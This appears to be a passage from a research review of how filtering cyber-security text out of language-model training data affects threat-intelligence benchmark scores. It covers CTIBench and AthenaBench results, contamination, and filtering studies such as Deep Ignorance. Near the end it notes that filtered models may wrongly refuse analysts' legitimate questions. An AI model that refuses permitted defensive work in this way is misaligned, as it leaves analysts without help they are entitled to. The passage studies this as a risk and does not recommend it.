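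The same pattern extends well beyond security. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.9% on competition mathematics and Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.9%. The larger model also did better on CTIBench, with 68.4% accuracy on weaknesses against 53.1%, and an F1 on techniques of 0.52 against 0.13. Training on intrusion reports would not explain the gain in mathematics, and whatever does explain it could also account for much of the gain in threat intelligence.

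Attribution scores also rise across successive OpenAI models, from 31% for GPT-4 to 35% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-5, but each newer model is more capable and was probably trained on more recent reports. The researchers say GPT-5 may also have a modest advantage because it generated some of the questions.

The attribution scores in the table may reflect differences in training data. Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beats Llama 3.1 8B on every task except attribution, where Llama leads by 24% to 17%. All three Llama models do better at attribution than all three Qwen models. Perhaps Meta's training data contained more about attacker groups. But with only 100 questions in the task, the 7-point difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and the two families differ in many other ways.

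More recent scores are scarce. The newest broad set for CTIBench appears to be Yang and colleagues', published in January 2026. GPT-5 led on multiple choice with 81.9%, compared with GPT-4's 71.0% in 2024, but several newer generations have since superseded it. On the attack techniques task, however, GPT-5 scored 0.58, below the older GPT-4.1 (0.70) and its own smaller version, GPT-5 Mini (0.68). OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.28, below the 20-billion-parameter version's 0.48. A larger model is unlikely to know less about attacks than a smaller one from the same family, so these gaps may come from how the models answer, such as how many techniques they list.

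### The plateau in weakness mapping

The top scores on the weakness task have barely changed. GPT-4 scored 72.0% on CTIBench's version in 2024. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues reported 72.8% for GPT-5, 73.0% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Their specialised model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 75.3%. Mosievskiy's classifier, with 125 million parameters, scored 75.6% in March 2026. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so the small models are not clearly better. Three of the models in the AthenaBench table also scored between 71% and 72%.

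Much simpler methods come close. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained several systems on CVE records from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 from 2024. One system used only weighted word counts from each description and could choose from just the 100 most common categories, yet it got 67.2% right. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters got 70.9% right after fine-tuning on the same records. Before fine-tuning, it got 25.7% right on a sample of 2,000 records. Both systems were wrong on the same 26% of the full test set.

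Those shared failures could mean that some descriptions are hard to classify, or that the official labels are inconsistent. The labels come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US standards agency NIST and the organisations that report vulnerabilities assign the categories. In one CTIBench item, a remote user can get into a SonicWall management system "using existing SSH key", a kind of login credential. The official answer is CWE-1188 (insecure default settings). In the item-level answers from Alam and colleagues, two of the five models chose CWE-798 (hard-coded credentials) and the other three chose other categories. The description doesn't mention a default, so CWE-798 is at least as easy to defend as the official answer.

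Mosievskiy measured the inconsistency by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel the database. Claude's label matched the official category for 73.1% of the 244,866 records that already had one, close to the plateau. Agreement rose to 84.5% when a broader or narrower version of the official category also counted. For example, an analyst might label the same flaw CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, or the narrower CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow, but CTIBench accepts only the official choice.

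Mosievskiy then reviewed 100 of the disagreements by hand and judged Claude clearly more accurate in 72, the official label clearly more accurate in 3, and the other 25 ambiguous or acceptable either way. However, Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, was not a CWE specialist, and could see Claude's reasoning.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, found fewer outright mistakes. They ran an auditing system that reads the software patch and code as well as the description on 15,556 records for open-source software. Its category matched the official one exactly for 49.7% of records. It classed another 31.4% of the official labels as defensible and 3.6% (564) as probably wrong, and human reviewers confirmed 434 of those 564 errors. The system gets about 15% of categories wrong on a hand-checked set, so the 49.7% partly reflects its own errors. The results suggest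 that the main problem is records with more than one reasonable category.

This explains a good part of the plateau, but probably not all of it. When Mosievskiy accepted broader and narrower categories, the classifier's score on CTIBench rose from 75.6% to 86.5%, which recovers a little under half of the missing points. The rest must be a mix of wrong labels, descriptions that leave out the cause, and real mistakes by the classifier. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, still confuse neighbouring categories when they look for flaws in code. That is a different task, and the paper promotes a specialised competitor, but its finding suggests that better labels alone wouldn't bring every model to 100%.

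One system, Sec-Gemini v1, has scored well above the plateau. Burzstein and Tishchenko, in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (2025), reported a lead of at least 10.5% on this task, and Mosievskiy estimates the score from Google's chart at about 86%. But Sec-Gemini had access to current threat and vulnerability databases, so this is not a closed-book result, and the system may have been able to look up some of the official answers.

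Because scores plateau, a strong model could lose some relevant knowledge to filtering and still score about 72%. The small classifier is also evidence that the task hardly depends on intrusion reports. Mosievskiy built it by further training RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from 2019, on only CVE descriptions and categories, and it matched GPT-5.

The labels may soon become less consistent. Since April 2026, NIST has added categories and severity scores only to high-priority records, so future benchmarks will depend more on labels from the reporting organisations. Nong and colleagues found that the quality of those labels varies sharply.

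### Where memory seems to matter

The multiple-choice scores show the clearest signs of recall. In 2024, Alam and colleagues reran CTIBench's multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reason before answering. GPT-4's score went from 71.0% to 71.8% and Llama 3 70B's from 65.7% to 65.5%. Only GPT-3.5 gained much, and Llama 3 8B got worse. Reasoning can't supply a fact a model never learned, so we would expect these results if most of the questions test memory. But the facts they test come mainly from the catalogues, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models remember intrusion reports.

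GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B show a drop in attribution scores, as we would expect if they were relying on memory of reports, but the evidence is weak. The scores also depend heavily on how researchers set the questions. GPT-5 scored 39% on AthenaBench's attribution task but 89% on linking incidents to attackers in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which used a mixture of reworked benchmark questions and real reports.

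Memorised patterns can also mislead a model. Meng and colleagues sorted the failures of general models and specialised security systems by cause. One system attributed suspicious traffic at a financial network to QakBot malware because the technical traces looked similar, but the traffic came from IcedID. The researchers found "overfitted reasoning", in which a model applies a memorised pattern where it doesn't fit, in 18% of cases for the specialised systems and 3% for the general models. Removing intrusion reports from training data might therefore prevent a few wrong attributions as well as many right ones. The study can't show how many of each, because it didn't vary that data.

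Comparing released models can't show that balance either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score within half a point of each other on AthenaBench's technique, weakness and severity tasks, but GPT-5 leads by 8 points on attribution. This pattern could appear if Google had removed intrusion reports from Gemini's training data and kept the catalogues. It could also appear if OpenAI had happened to collect more security blogs, if GPT-5 benefited from having written the questions, or if it was lucky on a few of the 100 reports.

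## Experiments that add cyber text to a model

Several teams have tested a general model before and after training it further on cyber text. Because only the extra training differs, a change in score is easier to interpret than a gap in score between GPT-5 and Gemini. If extra intrusion reports greatly improved a model's ability to attribute attacks, the task would depend on such reports, and a model that had never read any would probably do badly. If they made no difference, either the task doesn't depend on them or the model had already read enough of them.

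The usual method is continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but in text from a single field. The experiments described here all added mixtures of catalogues, news, manuals and reports rather than intrusion reports alone, so they mainly show which task scores change when cyber text of any kind is added.

### Large gains on weakness categories, small ones elsewhere

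In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro compared two kinds of added text. One was a curated collection that included vulnerability records, blogs, books and security companies' websites. The other was text resembling the curated collection, which a small classifier picked out of FineWeb, a large cleaned-up collection of web pages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each collection separately and on both together.

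Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe a similar effort at Cisco in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. They scraped their own corpus from the web, gave extra weight to documents about how attackers operate, and trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on that corpus to make Foundation-Sec-8B.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) started from a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The web text also came from FineWeb, with some general educational text mixed in so that the model wouldn't forget other subjects. The curated text was security catalogues, hacking tutorials and tool manuals.

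The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the added training. CyberMetric is a set of 500 human-checked multiple-choice questions on general security knowledge, drawn from standards, research papers and books.

| Model and added text | Tokens added | Multiple choice, CTIBench | Weakness, CTIBench | CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus, curated | 0.19 billion | 64.2 → 66.1 | 59.1 → 61.0 | 85.6 → 86.0 |
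| Primus, web | 2.57 billion | 64.2 → 66.0 | 59.1 → 66.8 | 85.6 → 86.2 |
| Primus, both | 2.76 billion | 64.2 → 66.8 | 59.1 → 67.8 | 85.6 → 86.6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 62.3 → 66.2 | 63.0 → 72.0 | 84.8 → 84.8 |
| RedSage, web | 11.7 billion | 68.8 → 68.4 | 63.5 → 67.6 | 92.0 → 93.8 |
| RedSage, curated | 0.15 to 0.85 billion | 68.8 → 70.8 | 63.5 → 78.6 | 92.0 → 92.2 |
| RedSage, both | about 12 billion | 68.8 → 71.0 | 63.5 → 78.4 | 92.0 → 92.6 |

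Scores on the weakness task improved most in nearly every run, while CyberMetric scores hardly changed. That task has 1,000 records, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, but most of the gains are well above that. The main comparisons lack a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

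Foundation-Sec-8B's results suggest that these models' gains were narrow. On weaknesses, it scored 72.0%, slightly above the 70.9% of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size. But training on 5.1 billion tokens of security text made no difference to its CyberMetric score, which was 7 points below the larger model's and so had plenty of room to improve. Its score on SecBench, another broad test of security knowledge, fell by about 1 point.

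A small model may be able to explain cross-site request forgery but not give its CWE number, 352. Training on more text about CWE categories would fix that without adding much knowledge of security. General web corpora may also contain too little of this material. Kassianik and colleagues found that FineWeb's filter for English text would discard CVE descriptions, which are full of codes and abbreviations. Some standard quality filters they tried also removed pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases. Part of the gain may therefore come from restoring catalogue pages that ordinary data cleaning had removed by accident.

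Only Primus reports technique extraction on CTIBench after continued pretraining. F1 rose from 0.272 to 0.283 with the curated text, 0.301 with the web text and 0.314 with both. The order is plausible, but the test has only 60 descriptions. Kassianik and colleagues also say that their model, once fine-tuned to find ATT&CK techniques in threat reports, beat Llama 3.1 8B by over 10% in internal tests. That task is closer to an analyst's work, but they don't describe the tests.

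Intrusion reports made up little of Primus's curated text. Vulnerability records supplied 51% of its tokens, company websites 34%, and blogs and news 5%. The experts' entries on campaigns, attacker groups, malware, tools and reports made up just over 1%, and the 11,317 "reports" averaged 83 tokens each, about the length of a short paragraph. Results from this corpus are therefore weak evidence about the value of full accounts of attacks.

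### How a severity score produced half of a 15.88% gain

The best-known figure from Primus is a 15.88% improvement. Yu and colleagues computed it by adding up six scores that run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average error on the severity task, which is in CVSS points:

*aggregate = sum of six scores − average severity error*

With both kinds of text, this total rose from 2.294 to 2.658, a gain of 0.364. The severity error fell from 1.271 to 1.091 points, which accounts for 0.180 of the gain, or 49%. The 8.7-point improvement on weaknesses accounts for 0.087, or 24%, and technique extraction accounts for 12%.

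A drop of 0.18 in average error on a ten-point scale is small, but in this sum it counts as much as an 18-percentage-point rise in accuracy. Subtracting the error also lowers the starting total, which inflates any percentage gain. With AthenaBench's conversion, the severity score would rise from 83.5% to 85.8%, and the overall improvement would be 4.7%.

The 15.88% also doesn't show how much removing intrusion reports from the training data would lower performance, because half of that figure comes from severity ratings, which probably depend very little on such reports.

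### A comparison with fine-tuning held fixed

Models need fine-tuning on example conversations before they are much use as assistants, and security teams usually include cyber material in that stage too. When a finished security model beats an ordinary one, its lead may therefore come from the earlier training on cyber text or from the fine-tuning. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest of these experiments because it separated the two.

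They began with a small collection of 64.7 million tokens, which included CVE records, the MITRE catalogues, government guidance and 3,506 security reports. The reports supplied 13% of the tokens. Most of them were blog posts, which a language model selected from a set of 7,916 by keeping the 2,995 that were in English and about threat intelligence. This collection therefore has a larger share of text resembling intrusion reports than Primus's curated text does.

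Another language model then rewrote the collection in four styles, producing about 936 million tokens. It might turn the DockView record, for example, into a paraphrase, a textbook-style chapter on the flaw and a set of short questions and answers. For the fourth style, "security analysis", the model would receive the official labels, such as CWE-611 and the CVSS vector, and explain why they fit. The researchers call training on this material mid-training because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

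They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on the rewritten text and then fine-tuned it. They gave a second copy only the same fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for mitigations, which AthenaBench scores by F1. The scores for fine-tuning alone were calculated from the published differences.

| Test | Qwen3-8B as released | Fine-tuning only | Mid-training and fine-tuning | Effect of mid-training |
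|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques, AthenaBench | 9.4 | 44.5 | 60.2 | +15.7 |
| Weakness, CTIBench | 53.5 | 67.0 | 74.1 | +7.1 |
| Multiple choice, CTIBench | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.9 | +4.8 |
| Multiple choice, AthenaBench | 75.2 | 83.0 | 86.0 | +3.0 |
| Mitigations, AthenaBench | 5.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 | +2.0 |
| Attribution, AthenaBench | 15.0 | 22.0 | 23.8 | +1.8 |

Mid-training helped most on techniques and least on attribution, even though attribution should depend on intrusion reports more than any other task here. The attribution gain was only about two more correct answers out of 100, which could easily be chance.

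Reports may still matter for attribution, because the control model had already trained on much of the same material in another form. Its fine-tuning data contained 352 million tokens of cyber conversations that the researchers had generated from the same collection. Together, mid-training and fine-tuning raised attribution scores by 8.8 points over the released Qwen3-8B, and by 12.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter version. But the released models had different fine-tuning, so those larger gains have several possible causes.

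Ovadia and colleagues also repeated the mid-training with one style of rewriting left out each time.

| Mid-training text | Weakness | Techniques | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| All four styles | 74.1 | 60.2 | 23.8 |
| Without questions and answers | 71.5 | 58.2 | 25.0 |
| Without security analysis | 65.8 | 53.9 | 26.7 |
| Without textbook and blog style | 70.4 | 55.3 | 23.0 |
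| Without paraphrases | 72.4 | 60.1 | 23.7 |

Security analysis was only 7.5% of the mid-training tokens, but without it the entire gain on weaknesses disappeared. The model trained without it still saw 863 million tokens of rewritten cyber text, yet scored slightly below the model that had skipped mid-training. The gain on this task therefore probably came from practice in connecting descriptions with official labels. The gain on techniques shrank by less than half, perhaps because ATT&CK numbers also appear in the other styles. The paper's textbook-style example has the technique's number in its title.

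Attribution scores were highest without security analysis, but this is not evidence that such text does harm. Scores ranged from 19.0% to 26.7% with no clear pattern across these runs and four others that used a single style each. A 1.8-point effect is much smaller than that 7.7-point spread.

These runs can't isolate the effect of intrusion reports, because they remove ways of rewriting and keep all the sources. A model trained without paraphrases still trains on textbook chapters and questions based on the same 3,506 reports. The runs also differ in size, since the textbook and blog style supplied 63% of the tokens and questions and answers only 7%. To learn what the reports contribute, the researchers would have to remove them from the original collection and rewrite everything else as before.

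Another comparison suggests that the form of the text matters as well as its content. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 2.4 billion tokens of unrewritten text from their own collection and the Primus data, then fine-tuned it in the same way. It did worse than MiST on nearly every benchmark, even though it was trained on more than twice as much text. The number of tokens a filter removes is therefore a poor estimate of how much the filter harms the model.

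### Later training raises the same scores

A model can also improve on these benchmarks without continued pretraining. In Minerva, Alam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 32,000 exercises whose answers a program can check. For an exercise about DockView's flaw, the model would read the description and write eight answers. The program would reward any that gave CWE-611, and training would make such answers more likely.

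The table compares this with adding text. All the models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and Alam and colleagues tested them with the same prompts and scoring method. The Primus and Foundation-Sec versions underwent continued pretraining and then their own fine-tuning. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Primus | Foundation-Sec | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness, AthenaBench | 48.4 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 66.3 |
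| Techniques, AthenaBench | 17.4 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 32.0 |
| Mitigations, AthenaBench | 6.7 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 30.9 |
| Severity, AthenaBench | 76.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 | 82.6 |
| Multiple choice, AthenaBench | 67.6 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 71.9 |
| Questions about reports, CyberSOCEval | 64.8 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 63.0 |
| Finding names and other details, APTNER | 33.5 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 32.7 |
| Entities and relations, AnnoCTR | 50.7 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
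| Entities and relations, AZERG | 42.8 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Indicators of an attack, LANCE | 78.2 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 86.2 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning did better than either text-trained model on weaknesses, mitigations and severity, where the answer is an official label or rating. The text-trained models did better on multiple choice, which requires facts about particular malware and techniques. We would expect roughly this pattern if the added text supplied facts and reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to produce the right labels.

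The benchmarks in the last five rows test how well a model reads threat intelligence. In LANCE, for example, the model must identify which internet addresses, domains and file hashes in a report are signs of an attack. If models learned to read security reports mainly from cyber text, adding more of it should have helped. Both text-trained models gained about 3 points on CyberSOCEval but lost almost 19 on LANCE, and the other results are mixed. Their fine-tuning could explain the losses, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary models already read security reports about as well as their size allows.

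Reinforcement learning does have a limit that matters for filtering. It can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. If the model has a probability *p* of giving the right number, then

*chance that all eight attempts fail = (1 − p)⁸*

At a *p* of 5%, all eight tries fail about 66% of the time, so the model has at least one success to learn from in the remaining third of cases. At 0.1%, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. A filter might therefore do little lasting damage to a model's scores if it only weakened the model's memory of the catalogue. If it erased that memory, this kind of training would have almost nothing to reward.

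To get around this problem, Alam and colleagues also used a slowly updated copy of the model. When no attempt was fully right, the copy was given the correct answer and generated short explanations for it. The main model then trained on the best explanations that passed several checks. This raised the score on techniques from 32.0% to 48.4% and on mitigations from 30.9% to 42.1%. A developer could use the same method to put catalogue labels back into a filtered model without restoring any intrusion reports. Minerva's exercises include matching behaviour to attackers, but none of its twelve final tests covers attribution, so it is unclear whether such training would improve attribution.

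Training unrelated to security can also shift these scores. RedSage scored 76.7% on CTIBench's weakness task after fine-tuning. Suryanto and colleagues then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers from a general-purpose dataset, and its score fell to 70.6%. Someone who saw only the two scores might attribute the drop to data filtering.

However, the effect of earlier training on cyber text can persist through later training. Ovadia and colleagues gave MiST and the ordinary Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning on weakness and severity exercises, and MiST scored higher at every checkpoint.

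### Test answers in the training data

Contamination means a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, its answers or the records they are based on. It is hard to avoid in this field because benchmarks and training collections draw on the same public catalogues.

Primus's reasoning data is the clearest case of training on benchmark questions. Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview answer CTIBench questions, kept 2,402 correct solutions, and trained a model on them. These included 728 solutions for the 1,000 weakness records and 806 for a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They rightly left CTIBench out when they evaluated that model, and the Primus scores above come from models without this training. But a CTIBench score would be meaningless for the reasoning model, or for any later model whose developers added the public dataset to their corpus without noticing where it came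 from.

There is also reason to doubt RedSage's 78.6% on weaknesses. It is higher than the 74.2% that Suryanto and colleagues measured for GPT-5 and the 75.6% from Mosievskiy's small classifier, which was trained without CTIBench's records. Official labels are so inconsistent that a model can't easily gain such a lead by understanding the flaws better. It is unclear from the paper whether the curated run included a further collection with 194,134 records from the National Vulnerability Database. Such records normally include the official category, which is the correct answer on the test. The researchers describe a decontamination step for their own benchmark but don't mention one for CTIBench. The model may have memorised some answers, or it may have learned the database's labelling habits from other records.

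Ovadia and colleagues took more care to keep test material out of the training data. Before rewriting any text, they removed the CVE records used in CTIBench's weakness and severity tasks. They also kept multiple-choice questions out of the synthetic data and discarded any training sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item. MiST still reached 74.1% on the weakness task, so a model doesn't need the test records to do well on it.

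The 13-word rule can't catch paraphrases, though. Changing every thirteenth word of a copied passage would be enough to get past it. This matters for MiST's largest gain, 15.7 points on techniques, because AthenaBench's scenarios are GPT-5's rewritings of ATT&CK descriptions, and MiST trained on another model's rewritings of ATT&CK pages. Even if no sentence matches, the test covers almost exactly the material MiST trained on. That is a legitimate way to learn the catalogue, but the gain is weak evidence that MiST can recognise techniques in a real report.

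Minerva has a smaller problem. Alam and colleagues chose which saved version of each trained model to use partly by its score on a small public version of AthenaBench, and 900 of those questions are also in the final tests. This may have slightly favoured the trained models over the original ones. The answers to AthenaBench's weakness and severity questions shouldn't overlap with the training data, because those records are from 2025 and the training used vulnerabilities from before then.

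Contamination would exaggerate the loss from filtering if the filter removed the memorised records. Suppose a model trained on the full corpus has memorised the official category for 200 of 1,000 CVE records and gets 70% of the other 800 right. It scores (200 + 560) / 1,000, or 76%. A filtered model with the same skill and no memorised answers scores 70%. The measured loss is 6 points, but both models would be equally useful to an analyst working on a new vulnerability.

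### Why adding text is not the reverse of removing it

The models in these experiments had already been trained on a lot of security text. Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Suryanto and colleagues found tens of billions of tokens of cyber text in FineWeb alone. The model scored 93.8% on a set of multiple-choice questions about ATT&CK before they added any text, and only 94.0% after they had added all of it.

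Once a model has been trained on that much text, more of the same usually helps less and less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 20% on a test with no cyber text in its training data, 60% with 50 billion tokens of it and 62% with another 5 billion. Adding the last 5 billion raises the score by 2 points, while filtering out the original 50 billion would lower it by 40. An experiment that adds text could therefore show almost no gain on a task where filtering would cause a large loss. MiST's 1.8 points on attribution could be a case of this.

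These experiments can also overstate the effect of filtering. The model trains on the cyber text in a concentrated block near the end of its training, often in a form that suits the tests, whereas ordinary pretraining would scatter the same documents among trillions of other tokens. Text seen late may have an unusually strong effect, partly because models lose some earlier knowledge as they train on something new. Foundation-Sec-8B, for instance, fell from 61.7% to 59.3% on a broad test of academic knowledge. So the 15-point gain from RedSage's curated text doesn't mean that removing the same text from Qwen's pretraining data would have lowered its score by 15 points.

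The gains from MiST and RedSage are also a poor guide to what a model would lose if a filter removed intrusion reports but kept the catalogues. MiST's improvement on weaknesses depended on practice with official labels, and RedSage's curated text included the CWE catalogue.

Most of these results also come from models with 8 billion parameters, which have limited capacity for rare facts and so may benefit unusually from training on them again. MiST's full training raised the average benchmark score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 13.1 points but that of the 32-billion-parameter model by only 8.6. The larger model started with a higher score and had already been fine-tuned, so size may not fully explain the difference. A frontier model might gain still less from added reports because it retains more from those already in its training data. For the same reason, it could lose more if those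 reports were filtered out.

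## Experiments that remove text from training data

No published study appears to have trained one model with cyber text and another without it, then tested both on threat intelligence questions. Moonshot has reported removing some cyber text, but it tested only attack skills. Other researchers have removed text about biology and medicine and checked what else their models lost.

### Moonshot's late removal

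According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It filtered out both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot's exploit-writing test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Removing the data from training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

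An analyst's job involves little of this. The removal also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so both versions started from a model that had finished its main pretraining, which presumably included many intrusion reports. They might therefore score similarly on CTIBench's attribution task, which would reveal little about a model that had never read such reports.

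However much removing the text hinders defenders, the benefit is limited while attackers can use other models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, compared with 81.0% for the filtered K3.1 Pro.

### A biology filter that starts with keywords

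*Deep Ignorance* gives the fullest public account of filtering from the start of pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" phase with more instructional and specialist material.

The researchers wanted to keep the models from learning things that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2024 that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP comes with collections of documents on the hazardous subjects, and the biology collection has 24,453 documents.

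The filter had two stages. First, a language model read those documents and listed key terms, such as "pathogen", and a simple text search looked for the terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up 91.58% of the general text, stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which were dangerous. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and other text. Since most documents never reached the classifier, it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

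The researchers compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak version filtered the general documents the same way but applied the classifier to the flagged annealing documents, and removed only 4.96% of the annealing set. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the annealing documents that the keywords had flagged.

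A keyword list for cyber would also flag a lot of harmless text. "Payload" appears on pages about lorries, and "injection" on pages about vaccines. A classifier could easily recognize those pages as harmless. The freight company's report on the DockView break-in would be much harder to classify, because it describes the same actions as an attack manual, in the same words.

The researchers replaced the filtered text partly by repeating some of the remaining text, so that all the models trained on 550 billion tokens. In the weak version, they also added documents that had matched the keyword filter but that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. Without that step, a filter aimed at weapons would also have reduced the amount of ordinary biology in the training data, and the model's biology scores might have fallen for that reason alone.

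A developer could do the same for cyber by replacing intrusion reports with harmless security text, such as advice on passwords and patches. That would probably protect scores on broad security tests like CyberMetric, but it wouldn't teach the model how APT41 operates, so those scores would understate how much the filtering hurts analysts who use the model.

### Which harmless knowledge the researchers tested

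The filtered models scored close to chance on the hazardous biology questions. Filtering had only minor effects on the general tests, which covered reading, common sense and most of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless knowledge close to the target with MMLU's 454 high-school and college biology questions. With that many questions, a score of 55% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

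They left two other MMLU subjects, virology and medical genetics, out of both the general score and the biology score because the questions overlap too much with WMDP's. This is reasonable for testing whether a filter preserves unrelated knowledge, but the scores then omit the effect on the legitimate users who would lose the most, such as a virologist developing vaccines. Threat analysts would be in the same position under a cyber filter. Researchers who copied this design might exclude CTIBench because it overlaps with the hazardous material, and report only how well the model still answered questions about basic computing.

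In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm to performance on most benchmarks. They came to think that too little filtering is a more common problem than too much. That follows from their tests, but few of the questions require specialist knowledge. The paper itself warns that removing so much text may affect a model in ways standard benchmarks don't cover.

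The format of the questions also affects how large a loss looks. Always picking the longest option would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together. This test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

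On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to recover the missing knowledge by altering the models' internal activity. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but failed on the other, so they suspect it brought out test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology. If a filtered model could use similar tricks on CTIBench's 2,500 multiple-choice questions, a small drop in its score might understate how much knowledge it had lost.

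### How a general test misses one profession's loss

Chen and colleagues' study at Anthropic found a smaller effect on hazardous knowledge. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its 8.7-point advantage over chance. Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Those general results could look the same even if a filter had ruined a model for one profession. Only 100 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions are about computer security. Suppose a cyber filter cut the score on those from 70% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The model would get 45 more questions wrong, and its overall score would fall by

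*45 / 14,042 = 0.3 percentage points*

The standard error on a test of that size is about 0.4 points, so this loss would probably not count as significant.

Removing intrusion reports would change the MMLU score even less, because its security questions cover textbook subjects such as encryption and buffer overflows (programming mistakes that let data spill into neighbouring memory). A model can answer them without having read about a real attack. Coding tests require even less knowledge of attackers. A longer general test would reduce the standard error, but the lost points would still be a tiny part of the total.

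Developers and researchers usually name coding as the skill to protect when filtering cyber data. Moonshot, according to Reuters, removed cyber data "while retaining general coding skills". The LessWrong discussion under *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) includes interest in removing offensive cyber knowledge without compromising "non-security software engineering skills". A filter could preserve these skills and still make a model much less useful to threat analysts.

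### Removing words instead of whole documents

Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that removes whole documents also removes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a filter that works on single tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, and did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep.

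In experiments with models trained across a hundredfold range of computing power, filtering became more effective as the models grew. How much filtering weakens related skills may also change with model size, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

This method might suit intrusion reports. In the freight company's case, a token filter could remove the malicious XML file and the commands for stealing passwords, but keep the intruders' name, their victims and the dates. A model trained on the rest could still learn that this group attacks freight companies. But analysts also recognise groups by their technical habits, such as the job that runs at two every morning. If such a detail also teaches the attack, even a very precise filter can't remove it without losing information that helps identify the attacker.

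Filtering may also make a model worse at judging which requests to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two earlier studies in which models trained on a smaller amount of undesirable text were harder to teach correct refusals in that area. Analysts routinely paste malicious commands into a prompt and ask what they do. If a filtered model couldn't tell such a question from a request for help with an attack, it might refuse, and a benchmark would count the refusal as a wrong answer. Better fine-tuning might fix the refusals without restoring the removed text, so researchers would need to count them separately from incorrect answers.

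A different approach keeps training on ordinary text but regularly pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. *DETER* (2026) proposes this because of a trade-off in filtering: the text that remains still teaches some of the unwanted subject, and a deeper cut removes wanted abilities as well. In DETER, training alternates between a set number of normal steps and a set number of suppression steps. In its simplest form, a suppression step is

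*new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the prediction error on unwanted text*

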